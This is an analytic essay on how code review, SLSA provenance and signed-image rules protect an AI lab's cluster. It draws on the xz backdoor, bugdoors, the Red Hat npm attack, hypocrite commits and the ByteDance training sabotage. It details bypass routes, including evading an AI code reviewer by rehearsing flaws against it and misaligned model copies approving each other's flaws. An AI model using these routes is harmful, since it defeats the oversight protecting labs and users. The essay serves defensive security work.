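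Comparison is also hard in practice. Malka reports that a proposal for the Linux distribution NixOS to check archives against GitHub's copies does not really work, because legitimate archives so often differ from them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, calls the difference a feature. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates automatically from the repository, and for nine they could not establish where the code came from. A reviewer would therefore have to find the one bad file in a long list of generated files.

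Malka instead proposes building xz from both the release archive and the repository, then comparing the resulting libraries, which should be identical if the archive's extra files are harmless. NixOS can't build from the repository when it first needs xz, because that requires a tool that itself depends on xz, but it could run that build later. Even so, the comparison would probably have missed the backdoor on NixOS. The malicious script stopped unless it was running inside a Debian or RPM package build, so both NixOS builds would have produced the same clean library. Debian or Fedora would have had to make the comparison to detect the backdoor.

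PostgreSQL makes the archive itself reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository and check that the maintainer added nothing.

Code review didn't catch the backdoor because the project didn't require review. Even if it had, the only obvious reviewer would have been Collin, who was overworked and trusted Jia Tan, and the evidence was in binary test files that people can't read.

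### Tools that examine behaviour

Some recent tools monitor what code does during a build or a run, and a few might have detected both versions of the attack. Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) observe in *Build Code is Still Code* that compiling a program should not involve its test files. Their prototype, Foreman, runs each phase of a build, records which files that phase opens and checks them against a set of permissions. On the backdoored xz-utils, it gave two warnings, naming the two poisoned files. It would have flagged them wherever the trigger was stored.

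However, they wrote the permissions by hand for an attack they already understood. The earlier configuration phase legitimately reads test files, so forbidding that too would have produced dozens of false alarms. An attacker who knew the rule could hide the payload somewhere the compiler is allowed to read.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, test the finished program instead. Their tool, Lily, runs a new version on generated inputs for ten minutes and monitors its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version did not make on the same input. In trials, Lily caught on average 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. Xz-utils is not among the three historical backdoors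 that they say Lily would probably have stopped. Testing xz-utils by itself would probably not have triggered its backdoor, which became active only inside an SSH server.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on the compiled liblzma from 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. The models summarised the functions that had changed from 5.4.7 to 5.6.0, then judged whether the change was malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged it malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged it benign from its own summaries but malicious from GPT-5's. The case was famous by 2025, so the models may have recognised it from their training data, which makes the result weaker evidence that they could detect a backdoor nobody has yet described. Later models are considerably stronger, and a comparison like this needs neither the source code nor the maintainer's cooperation.

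### Faithful builds of a malicious release

The xz 5.6.0 release looked legitimate to distributions. The archive came from the project's official page with a valid signature by a listed maintainer. Debian's builders compiled it using its build files, which ran the script hidden in the test files. Debian then published the package under its own signature. Users who checked that signature could correctly conclude that the package came from Debian and that nobody had altered it in transit.

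Each organisation in the chain vouched for its own step and relied on the previous one for everything else. Debian's signature covered the build, but Debian relied on Jia Tan for the content. An AI lab that built an image on Debian's testing version in mid-March 2024 would have added a third signature, and its cluster would have started the image.

Distributions could not be sure the damage was limited to the xz package, because the malicious script had run on their build machines. On 30 March Debian stopped its builds and reinstalled those machines from its stable version. Arch Linux and Haiku responded by switching their xz packages to source taken directly from the repository.

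### Debian images on Docker Hub

Seventeen months after the disclosure, anyone could still download official Debian images that contained the backdoor. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reports 12 of them on Docker Hub, the largest public registry. The ten with tags all date from 11 March 2024. Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on top of these, and found more than 35 affected images in total. Several were the newest version in their repository. The search covered only Debian and a hand-made list of repositories, out of nearly 12 million on Docker Hub, so the true number is probably higher.

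On 6 August 2025 a Binarly researcher asked Debian to remove the ten tagged images. Debian's cloud team closed the report the same day because it did not maintain the images, and referred him to the people who did (Debian, 2025). They declined to remove them. Tianon Gravi, one of the maintainers, said that the images were very old, that an attack through them was barely feasible, and that they came from development versions "that shouldn't be used in production anyhow" (It's FOSS, *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*). According to The Hacker News (2025), the maintainers had deliberately kept the images as a "historical curiosity".

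Debian has a good case that the practical risk is low. An attacker would need Jia Tan's private key, network access to the container and an SSH server running inside it, and most containers do not run one. Binarly partly agrees, but objects to leaving a network-reachable backdoor available for public download.

The incident matters for a signed-image rule because the affected images are still authentic Debian images with the same digests. If a lab built on one of them in March 2024 and signed the result, that signature is still valid. Keyless signing makes no difference, because the verifier checks only whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Pinning a base image by digest protects against a moved tag, but it also keeps the lab on the bad version until somebody changes the pin.

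The cluster therefore needs another way to identify code known to be bad, such as a list of digests to refuse. A list of Debian's 12 digests would miss the images built on top of them, because those images have their own digests. Docker Hub has no way to look up which images derive from a given base. But a derived image normally keeps its base's layers, so a lab can search its own registry for the bad layer's digest.

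### Bugdoors

The backdoor that Freund found in xz was clearly deliberate, but the same attacker may also have sabotaged xz with a change that could pass for a mistake. In late February 2024, Jia Tan changed the code that checks whether a computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. The check compiles a small test program, and the new version contained a subtle typo that prevented the program from ever compiling. The check would therefore always fail, and xz would run without Landlock's protection.

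A bugdoor is a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. *ROSA* (2025) describes bugdoors as bugs that attackers inject for later use by those who know of them. Lins and colleagues add that the author must be able to argue plausibly that the flaw was a genuine bug. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) warns that a good backdoor can be "indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake", so investigators need other indicators of intent.

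Bayes' rule shows why the code itself proves so little:

odds that the flaw is deliberate, given the code = odds beforehand × P(code | deliberate) / P(code | mistake)

Nobody hides a disguised program in a test file by accident, so the probability that an honest maintainer would have produced the xz test files is practically zero. Finding them makes the odds of malice overwhelming, whatever they were before. With a well-made bugdoor, a backdoor that looks like an ordinary bug, an honest programmer could just as easily have written the same lines. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so finding the flaw does not change the odds. If one in a thousand such flaws is deliberate, to take an invented figure, then even after a reviewer has found one and understood it perfectly, the probability that the author planted it is still only one in a thousand.

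Any other evidence of intent has to come from outside the code, from who wrote it and what else they did. People now read the Landlock typo as sabotage because Jia Tan released the backdoor the same week. Without the backdoor, somebody would have fixed the typo as an ordinary mistake. Cox points out that the commit lists Collin as the person who applied it, so either Collin missed the typo or someone forged his name.

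In November 2021, Jia Tan submitted a change to libarchive, another widely used compression project, that replaced a safer text-printing function with a less safe one. The maintainers accepted it. Lins and colleagues could not say whether the change was related to the later xz-utils attack.

This uncertainty also distorts the statistics. GitHub examined 521 security advisories and linked 17% to explicitly malicious behaviour. Any bugdoor (a backdoor disguised as an accidental bug) that passed as a mistake would be counted in the other 83%.

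Uncertainty about intent also made the clean-up laborious. Once the project knew Jia Tan was hostile, it had to treat every earlier contribution as a possible bugdoor. Collin went through almost three years of commits, eight of which were definitely malicious. The project also removed the ifunc code, whose contributor may or may not have been part of the plot.

Only the holder of one private key could use the xz backdoor, but anyone who finds a bugdoor can exploit it, and an honest colleague may fix it without suspecting that it was deliberate. For a company employee, the advantages of a bugdoor may still outweigh these drawbacks. Lins and colleagues observe that contracts and courts deter employees only weakly, because an attacker will act in a way that allows plausible deniability. A lab that finds hidden malware under an engineer's name can dismiss the engineer and call the police. If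 it finds a missing check, it will most likely ask for a correction, possibly from the same engineer.

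## What code review can establish about a change

A lab can ask an engineer to correct a missing check only if somebody notices it, which is mostly the job of code review. Premise 4, that the source contains only approved changes, depends on whether the review took place, while premise 5, that the approved changes are harmless, depends on how good the review was. A signed record of approval helps only with premise 4, because the record is the same whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or approved it without reading it.

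### Source levels 1 to 4

SLSA's *Source* assigns each branch of a repository a level based on what the source control system can prove about how each revision got there. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Requirement | What an insider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Source Level 1 | The code is in a version control system, which gives every revision its own identifier | Rewrite the history to hide a change |
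| Source Level 2 | The system prevents rewriting, and signs a record of who made each change and when | Add a harmful change alone, under their own name |
| Source Level 3 | The system enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches, such as passing tests | The same, unless those rules include review |
| Source Level 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on the protected branches | Get the change past a colleague, or enlist one |

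At Level 4 the two people can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, so an edit after approval needs a new review. An approval for one branch does not carry over to another. The system must also show reviewers clearly what the change does. The specification has only one sentence about the review itself, which says it "should" cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. The other conditions use "must".

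A SLSA level also covers only revisions made since the organisation adopted the rules. If somebody switches a rule off for a while, that rule's record restarts at the next protected revision. A lab that reached Level 4 last month can still be shipping a flaw that one engineer added the year before.

The source control system issues a short signed statement of each revision's level for use in automatic checks. The specification lists only the values 0 to 3 for that statement, which looks like an oversight. However, the specification lets an organisation add its own properties, so a lab could use one to require two-party review at admission.

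These records can be trusted only if the system that issues them can be. In 2021 an attacker broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language used for websites, and inserted two malicious commits. SLSA describes a subtler attack, in which an employee of the hosting service sends altered source to one customer's builder and the normal source to everyone else, including that customer's reviewers.

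### Red Hat's unreviewed commits

On 1 June 2026, malicious versions of software libraries from Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, appeared on npm with valid provenance. Early reports, such as Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026), could not explain how the attacker got in. The final bulletin, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), traces the attack to a malicious extension for VS Code, a code editor. The attacker took over a GitHub account through the extension and used the account on 29 May.

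The attacker did not try to get a change approved. According to Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026), the account pushed orphan commits to two repositories. An orphan commit has no parent, so it is not part of the history of the main branch, and a review rule on the main branch does not apply to it. These commits added a small workflow that did three things:

1. It started whenever anyone pushed to any branch.
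2. It asked GitHub for a token proving the workflow's identity.
3. It ran a disguised script that used the token to publish to npm.

The releases came in two waves, the first lasting 33 seconds and the second under three minutes. Red Hat counted 32 compromised packages, and Snyk put their combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. When installed, the packages ran a program that stole credentials and tried to spread. Red Hat found no compromised version in any of its products.

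The provenance correctly named the repository and the workflow. As in the GHAPPIER attack, premise 3 held and premise 4 failed. But the GHAPPIER attacker's commit was on the main branch, where a verifier would expect it, while the Red Hat attacker's never reached that branch. A verifier that required every source revision to be in the protected branch's history would have rejected all 32 packages. A verifier that required a Source level above 0 would also have rejected them, because a revision without a signed level statement counts as Level 0.

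If verification enforces Level 4, someone who steals one account has only one of the two approvals needed. They must still submit the change openly and get a colleague to approve it, which may not be hard if the colleague trusts the account's owner.

Reviewing the change could have been dangerous. Red Hat reports that the attacker also altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the folders. Snyk tells victims to check the settings of code editors and AI coding agents for such hooks. A reviewer who downloads a branch to try it may therefore run the attacker's code before reading it, so a lab should have reviewers read changes in a browser or on an isolated machine.

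Red Hat says it corrected its push protection afterwards. Snyk recommends giving the publishing identity only to specific branches and workflows. The equivalent for a lab is a builder that signs only images built from the protected branch.

### Genuine approvals of bad changes

SLSA's draft threat analysis describes several ways to get around a review rule. One person can propose a change from one account and approve it from another. Where documentation is exempt from review, an attacker can name a malicious program help.md. An attacker can also submit a request with one commit that adds malicious code and another that removes it, so the reviewer sees no net change but the bad revision enters the history. An administrator can switch the rule off, push a change and switch it on again. SLSA proposes a technical remedy for each, such as forbidding exceptions or requiring a review of every commit.

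SLSA lists three other threats as "not currently addressed":

- Two trusted people collude.
- The author tricks the reviewer with a change that looks benign, such as the bugdoors that Jia Tan may have planted in xz.
- The reviewer approves without reading, which developers call rubber stamping.

In each case the signed record is genuine and the branch meets Level 4. SLSA suggests requiring more reviewers or more senior ones to counter collusion, but warns of diminishing returns.

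How much these gaps matter depends on their relative size. Let c be the chance that the second person is in on the plan, r the chance that an honest reviewer approves without reading, and d the chance that one who does read finds the flaw. Then

chance that review stops a planted flaw = (1 − c) × (1 − r) × d

With invented figures of 0.01 for c, 0.2 for r and 0.5 for d, review stops about 40% of planted flaws. Ruling out collusion (c = 0) would barely change that. Getting every reviewer to read the change (r = 0) would raise it to about 50%, and raising d to 0.75 instead would raise it to 59%. A lab can reduce r through management, for example by limiting how many changes one person reviews in a day, but estimating d requires measurement.

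### Hypocrite commits

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's reviewers by sending its maintainers small patches that fixed minor problems but were also meant to introduce security flaws. They called such patches hypocrite commits in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, which a leading security conference accepted for 2021.

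The flaws were use-after-frees, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then goes on using it. An attacker who controls what the program puts there next may be able to take over the machine. A use-after-free has three conditions. The program must release the memory, it must use the memory, and the use must come after the release. Many places in the kernel already meet some of these conditions but not all, and bug-finding tools don't flag them because there is no bug yet. Linux maintainers also turn down purely preventive patches. An attacker can therefore look for a place where only one condition is missing and add it.

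Wu and Lu wrote software that found 921 places where a patch might add a release and 4,657 where it might add a use. Within a week, one researcher looked through 100 of each and chose three.

One of the three patches began with a real but minor bug. A function reserved two blocks of memory, and if it could not get the second, it stopped without releasing the first. The patch added a line that released it. But the code that had called the function held another reference to the first block and would use it later. The added line looks correct to a reviewer, and the code that makes it wrong is in a function the patch does not change.

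Wu and Lu sent the patches from Gmail accounts unconnected to the university. They planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, ask the maintainer not to apply it, and supply a correct one.

Their paper presents the result as proof that the attack is practical, but later accounts give it less support. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, counted four patches with an intended flaw, in a report reproduced in destinyland's Slashdot post *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was accidentally harmless. A 2021 message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall suggests that the patch's author had misunderstood a kernel function, and adds that this patch did go into the kernel. The maintainers accepted none of the other three, though the flaw was not always among their reasons.

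Three rejections provide very little information about d. A review process that let through 63% of such patches would still reject three in a row about one time in twenty. A maintainer who rejects a patch for some other reason has not detected anything, and might accept a tidier version later.

### The dispute over consent

The maintainers had not agreed to take part. When Wu and Lu announced the paper, a group of security professionals and academics wrote to the conference's chairs, objecting that the study appeared to experiment on people (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*).

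Wu and Lu (2020) replied in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they had studied a process, not individuals, and that no flawed patch had gone beyond the e-mail exchanges. They admitted that they had not consulted the university's ethics board at the start because they had not considered the work human research. The board later exempted it. Wu and Lu also apologised for wasting the maintainers' time and wrote that they had not found a better way to run the test.

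The dispute resumed in April 2021, when another Minnesota developer posted a faulty patch based on the output of an experimental analysis tool. Kernel developers suspected that the sabotage was continuing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, proposed reverting 190 of the university's past patches, and volunteers had to review them all again. Most were acceptable, and about 42 were still due for removal at the time of LWN's report.

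Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April. They wrote that they should have first asked the community's leaders to approve the study's goals and methods. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed".

The critics were right about consent, and the withdrawal letter in effect describes how to run such a test properly. An AI lab is well placed to do this, since it can tell its engineers that a small team will sometimes submit planted flaws, have that team stop each one before it merges, and count how many the reviewers catch. Engineers who know about the drills will probably read more carefully, which is a benefit if the drills are frequent but may make the measured catch rate somewhat too high if they are rare.

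### Catch rates for accidental flaws

The more useful numbers in the withdrawn paper come from the kernel's history. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free flaws from January 2015 to August 2020, separated those that maintainers had blocked in review from those that had entered the kernel, and computed

catch rate = blocked / (blocked + merged)

They then did the same for flaws with features that make them harder to see.

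| Feature of the flaw | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.6% |
| In code that runs only after an error | 42.0% |
| Two references to the same memory | 38.4% |
| A function that releases memory as a side effect | 36.3% |
| Two parts of the program running at the same time | 19.4% |

Wu and Lu call these rates upper bounds because nobody has found all the flaws that got through. That is reasonable, but the rates would be too low if maintainers had blocked flaws without leaving a record the researchers could count.

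These were also honest mistakes. Someone planting a flaw can choose its features, so the bottom row is a better guide to a skilled attacker than the top row. A flaw that gets through review may also last a long time. One patch seemed to fix a reference-counting error in the kernel but introduced a use-after-free that stayed there for five years.

The kernel's reviewers were mostly volunteers with simple checking tools, and kernel code is harder to read than most of what goes into a training image. A lab may well do better, but it should not assume 90% without testing.

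### How many attempts an attacker gets

Even a 90% catch rate is weaker than it sounds when a caught flaw passes for a mistake. Wu and Lu point out that a malicious committer whose patch fails can simply try another. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If being caught ends the attempt, because the lab dismisses the engineer, the chance is only 10%.

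| Catch rate | Succeeds if the first catch ends it | Succeeds within ten attempts if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 56.6% | 43% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

The real situation is somewhere between the two columns. If the lab recognises a caught flaw as deliberate with probability q and then removes the author, an attacker with up to ten attempts against a 90% catch rate succeeds 34% of the time when q is 0.2 and 18% when q is 0.5, compared with 65% when q is zero. Recognising one in five caught flaws as deliberate therefore nearly halves the attacker's chances, even with the catch rate unchanged.

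The code of a good bugdoor doesn't reveal intent, so a lab has to look for patterns across many changes. Source Level 2 ties each change to an authenticated person, which lets the lab count the security flaws that reviewers have caught from each engineer. But some honest engineers will also have high counts. If honest engineers average one caught flaw a year, and the flaws arrive at random, about 0.4% of them will have five or more in a given year, or about four people in a lab with 1,000 engineers. Five caught flaws are therefore a reason to reread an engineer's other changes, but not to dismiss the engineer. An attacker who tries only once a year will not stand out, because honest engineers average as many caught flaws.

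### Automated searches for planted backdoors

Software can read every change, which removes the rubber-stamping problem, but then false alarms become the main cost.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested their tool Lily, which compares a program's behaviour before and after a change, on 432 safe commits and 13 backdoored ones. Its false-alarm rate was 0.2%. If one commit in 100,000 at a lab contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 200 false alarms for every 100,000 commits and have a 90% chance of catching the real one, so only about one alarm in 220 would be genuine. A lab could still check 200 alarms, especially since most false ones in the test came from predictable sources such as large merges, and Lily narrows each alarm to under a dozen lines. A tool that wrongly flagged a fifth of safe commits would raise 20,000 alarms, and reviewers would probably stop reading them.

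Lily monitors only a program's requests to the operating system. It would probably catch a hidden command that opens a remote login, but it could miss a removed permission check, because the program would make the same requests as usual, but for an unauthorized user.

Language models can in principle judge what code is for. On 18 October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans suspicious files, ran its AI analysis on 9,981 new Mac programs, using only the compiled files. The analysis flagged 164 as malicious, whereas more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. After manual review, VirusTotal judged 30 files flagged by Microsoft's engine to be harmless. These results concern malware in general, where the whole program is often hostile, so they may not apply to a backdoor planted in a small part of a program that otherwise does its job.

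Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that problem. The software company hid backdoors in compiled programs of about 40 megabytes and gave AI agents the reverse-engineering tools that human analysts use. It tested 26 models on 33 tasks, some of which used clean programs to check for false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the backdoor 49% of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, 37%. Quesma reported that even the best model frequently flagged safe software.

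Anthropic and its competitors have released much stronger models since that test in February 2026, so a lab could now achieve at least 49%. Source code should also be easier to review than compiled programs, because the reviewer can see names, comments and the exact lines that changed. A lab would still need to know the false-alarm rate on its own code before it could let a model block changes.

An insider who can run the same automated reviewer can privately test a planted flaw against it, revise the flaw, and submit only the version that passes. Better models do not remove this weakness. The insider can make the ten attempts in the calculation above without penalty and without leaving a record in the repository. Nobody can test a flaw against a human colleague this way. A lab can make such testing harder by keeping the reviewing model's instructions secret and by logging who uses it and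 what they ask it to examine.

### Changes written by AI agents

In April 2021 a faulty patch from an automated tool was enough to convince experienced kernel developers that they were under attack. Engineers now hand whole changes to AI agents, which produce far more code than that tool did, including accidental flaws. As these flaws become more numerous, an engineer who adds one deliberately can more easily explain it away by blaming the agent.

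SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so a model's approval does not count towards the two that Level 4 requires. If an agent submits a change from its own account, two people have to review it. SLSA's draft threat analysis requires the same for changes by robots, and advises not counting the robot as one of the two.

The specification lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, and bots that copy code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent fits this requirement badly, because the engineer who writes its instructions decides what it does, and text in the files it reads can also change its behaviour. The draft instead recommends removing exceptions altogether.

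The number of approvals a change needs depends on whose account submits it. A change written by an engineer's agent needs one colleague's approval if the engineer submits it, because the engineer then counts as the author, but two approvals if the agent submits it. Teams in a hurry will prefer to have the engineer submit it, and the record doesn't show whether the engineer read the code. The colleague may also read it less carefully, assuming that the engineer has already checked it.

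If an agent produces 20 changes a day and two people each spend 15 minutes reviewing every change, the strict rule requires ten hours of human time per agent per day. A lab that runs hundreds of agents cannot do that for every change, and the obvious substitute for a human reviewer is another model.

### When one model writes and reviews

A second reviewer adds protection to the extent that it catches what the first one missed:

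chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 20% of planted flaws. If their misses are independent, 4% of the flaws get past both. If B misses 70% of the flaws that A misses, 14% get past both. If A and B are copies of one model with the same instructions, close to 20% get past both, and the second approval adds almost nothing. The same reasoning applied to builders that share a compiler.

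Review is less reliable when the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model. An ordinary bug in the model's code probably comes from something the model misunderstands, and the reviewing copy is likely to misunderstand it too. If somebody has tampered with the model, or its training has left it with goals the lab did not intend, both copies have the same reason to let a flaw through, even if they never communicate. SLSA's rule against one person controlling two accounts guards against the same problem, and by that standard two accounts run by one model are a single party.

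| Who writes and who approves | Meets the two-person rule? | What has to go wrong for a planted flaw to pass |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes, a colleague approves | Yes | The engineer is malicious and the colleague misses the flaw or helps |
| An engineer submits an agent's change, a colleague approves | Yes | The agent or the engineer plants the flaw, and the others miss it or do not read |
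| An agent submits, one engineer approves | No | The agent plants the flaw and one person misses it |
| An agent submits, a copy of the same model approves | No | The model is compromised |
| An agent submits, another company's model approves | No | One model plants the flaw and the other misses it |

A model from another company is a better second reviewer than a copy of the first model because it is less likely to make the same errors. Wheeler's test uses an unrelated compiler for the same reason. The two models' errors may still overlap, because companies train models on much of the same public code. Whoever administers the reviewing system can also change the instructions given to both models.

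The safest use of a reviewing model is to let it block a change but never approve one. It can then flag any line, even when the human reviewers are tired, and a compromised model can at worst waste their time. Adding the model can still weaken review. Suppose a human reviewer catches 50% of planted flaws alone. The lab adds a model that independently catches 60%, and the human, now expecting the model to find problems, reads less carefully and catches only 20%. Together they catch 68%, so the lab measures an improvement. But an insider who has rehearsed against the model and learned to evade it only has to get past the human, and now succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%.

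## What a signed-image rule stops inside an AI lab

Code review protects a cluster only if the cluster rejects unreviewed code. Without a signed-image rule, an engineer who expects a colleague to object to a change can build the image on a laptop and run it on the cluster anyway.

Four things on a lab's cluster are worth attacking. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model. A training run can occupy hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks, so a saboteur can do great damage without stealing anything. Evaluation results inform the decision to release a model, so someone who falsifies a safety test could get a dangerous model approved. Credentials, such as the tokens that jobs use to read storage, can give an attacker access to the other three.

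### Six attackers and one pipeline

Suppose the researcher's lab builds and runs her data-loading image under these arrangements:

1. Every change to the main branch needs a colleague's approval.
2. A builder makes the image from the repository, and a separate service signs it. No engineer holds a signing key.
3. The cluster starts the image only if it has that service's signature and build provenance that names the lab's repository and main branch.
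4. Five hundred people can start jobs, and any job that uses this image can read the model weights.

Each attacker below wants to run a program on the cluster that copies the weights to a server outside the lab.

| Attacker | What the signed-image rule does | Premise that fails | Easiest way round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with stolen registry credentials | Blocks the altered image | 1, and the check detects it | Point a tag at an old signed image that has a known flaw |
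| Thief with a researcher's laptop | Blocks an image built on the laptop; forces new code through review under the researcher's name | 5, if a colleague approves the thief's change | Start a genuine image with a malicious command |
| Insider without commit rights | Blocks the insider's own image | None | Log in to a running job, or alter data that a job reads |
| Insider with commit rights | Forces the change through review under the insider's own name | 5 | Write a flaw that looks like a mistake |
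| Attacker inside a build job | Nothing for the image that the job builds; blocks images the attacker makes elsewhere | 3 | None needed |
| Administrator of the builder or signing service | Nothing | 2 or 3 | None needed |

An outsider with registry credentials can upload any file but cannot get the signing service to sign it. The next researcher who starts the image gets an error message instead of the attacker's program. The attacker could still move the tag "data-loader:v42" to an image that the lab signed a year ago and that contains a security flaw discovered since. The cluster accepts this image because its signature is genuine. The lab can prevent this by naming images by digest, or by refusing images whose provenance is older than, say, 90 days.

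The laptop thief has an easier time, because a request to start a job contains the command to run and its arguments as well as the name of an image. Research images nearly always include Python, so the thief can request the genuine data-loading image and have Python download and run a script. The signature is valid, the builder was honest, and a colleague reviewed every line in the image. All five premises hold, yet the cluster runs the thief's code next to the weights. The thief can do the same without any special command through a notebook server, a program in which researchers type code and run it at once.

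The most important detail of the rule is whether it covers commands as well as images. Before the lab adopted the rule, 500 people could each run code of their choice next to the weights without anyone else's help, and they still can if the rule covers only images.

The rule stops an insider without commit rights, such as a technician or a data analyst, from running a home-made image. But an insider who can open a shell on a training machine doesn't need one. The cluster checks an image when it starts a job, and that check doesn't cover what people do inside the job afterwards.

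### An insider who can commit code

An insider with commit rights can propose a harmful change, and the resulting image will have a valid signature. But the rule requires the harmful code to enter the repository, under the insider's name and a colleague's, before it can run. If somebody later finds the code, the lab can use provenance to list every image that contains it, and the cluster's logs to list every job that ran those images. Without the rule, the insider could build an image, run it and delete it, leaving the lab with only a log entry containing the deleted image's digest.

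The insider has to take that route only if the cluster checks the details. SLSA's draft threat analysis describes several ways to get a genuine build of code that nobody approved:

- Build from an experimental branch that has no review rule.
- Send the builder custom build steps in place of those in the repository.
- Run the project's debugging workflow instead of its release workflow.
- Pass in a compiler setting that changes what the approved source does.

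In each case the provenance is accurate, so the cluster has to compare the repository, branch, build steps and parameters with the expected values.

The pace of research is a harder problem. Suppose 200 researchers each run 20 altered versions of their code a day, and each version takes ten minutes to review. The lab would need about 667 hours of review a day, enough to occupy 83 of the 200 researchers full time. No lab would accept that, so labs will exempt experimental jobs.

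Google has made a similar exemption in its own signed-image rule for Borg, the system that runs its clusters. *Binary Authorization for Borg* excludes the iterative development of machine-learning code from human review before deployment, and substitutes other controls that it does not describe. Google also lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data. That condition suits a company whose developers can mostly work without live user data, but it suits an AI lab badly, because researchers need the weights to fine-tune a model, evaluate it or study its internals. Exempting their jobs would loosen controls on the jobs that a thief would choose.

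One of Google's looser policies, available to services without access to sensitive data, requires only that code be auditable, meaning that Google can trace the image to human-readable source code. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the developer never submitted it to the main repository. As a compromise, a lab could let researchers run unreviewed code in experiments, provided that the lab's builder made the image from a saved copy of the source. The resulting record should deter employees who expect to stay. It would do little against someone who plans to leave the country with the weights, because the lab would check the record only after the theft.

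### An attacker in the builder

Malicious code can enter a build job through a dependency, as the Axios release entered OpenAI's signing workflow. Because the lab signs in a separate service, that code can corrupt only what the job builds. But the same dependency may be in most of the lab's images, in which case the malicious code is in most of its build jobs.

A build service can also give engineers access to a running build. SLSA's draft gives the example of a service that lets a project's owner log in to find out why a build fails, which also lets the owner change the output by hand. SLSA's remedy is to record the login as a parameter in the provenance, so that the verifier detects an unexpected parameter and rejects the image. If a lab allows such logins without recording them, every project owner can tamper with a build as an attacker inside it could.

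A signed-image rule does not stop an administrator of the signing service, who can sign an image built anywhere, or an administrator of the cluster, who can edit the list of approved identities or turn the check off. A lab can require two signatures from separately administered systems, so that signing such an image takes two people. Changing the policy should also take two people. At Google, defining or changing a service's policy is a code change, so a second person has to review it.

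When a service fails, engineers may need to run a fix that nobody has reviewed, and Google lets them skip the check with a special flag. The engineer has to write a justification. The system logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, a separate check looks for running jobs that do not meet current policy, including those started under the emergency procedure. An insider on call could therefore still run anything, but two teams would be notified. If the insider is stealing model weights, the usefulness of that notice depends on whether somebody reads it before the copying ends.

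### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that, according to an internal notice, the intern did this in June and July because of a grievance over how the team shared its resources (虎嗅 (2026)). ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The trial court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to return all internship wages. The appeal was still undecided in October 2026.

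On a podcast that month, the intern admitted using a program written by GPT to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. The intern said the other person had taken too many processors and the team's leader had done nothing, but denied touching anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning". Within a day, five former colleagues published a much longer list of accusations, going back to March 2024. 虎嗅's *双面田柯宇* (2026) sets out their evidence, and warns that it is one side's account and that the intern had not yet responded to its details.

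| What the former colleagues allege | Whether a signed-image rule would have applied |
|---|---|
| Noise mixed into text features that a project kept on a shared drive | No, because the features were data and not part of any image |
| An altered PyTorch file in the container environment of a training machine | Not if the change came after the job started |
| Shell commands passed between machines through files on the shared drive | To the program that read the files, if it was in the image, but not to the commands |
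| A script that killed chosen jobs by their ID | No, because stopping a job is a matter of permissions |
| A demonstration of the intern's image model that secretly ran PixArt, an open-source model | Only under a policy that requires readable source |

The alleged noise shows how little a signed-image check covers. The colleagues' project trained an image generator on text features, which are lists of numbers that represent captions. They say a function added random noise to these lists, then rescaled them to their original overall size. The usual monitoring statistics looked normal, but the lists no longer gave the model usable information about the captions. The project's author spent weeks adjusting training settings and checking storage. Training recovered after he deleted the stored files, downloaded fresh ones from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, and locked their permissions.

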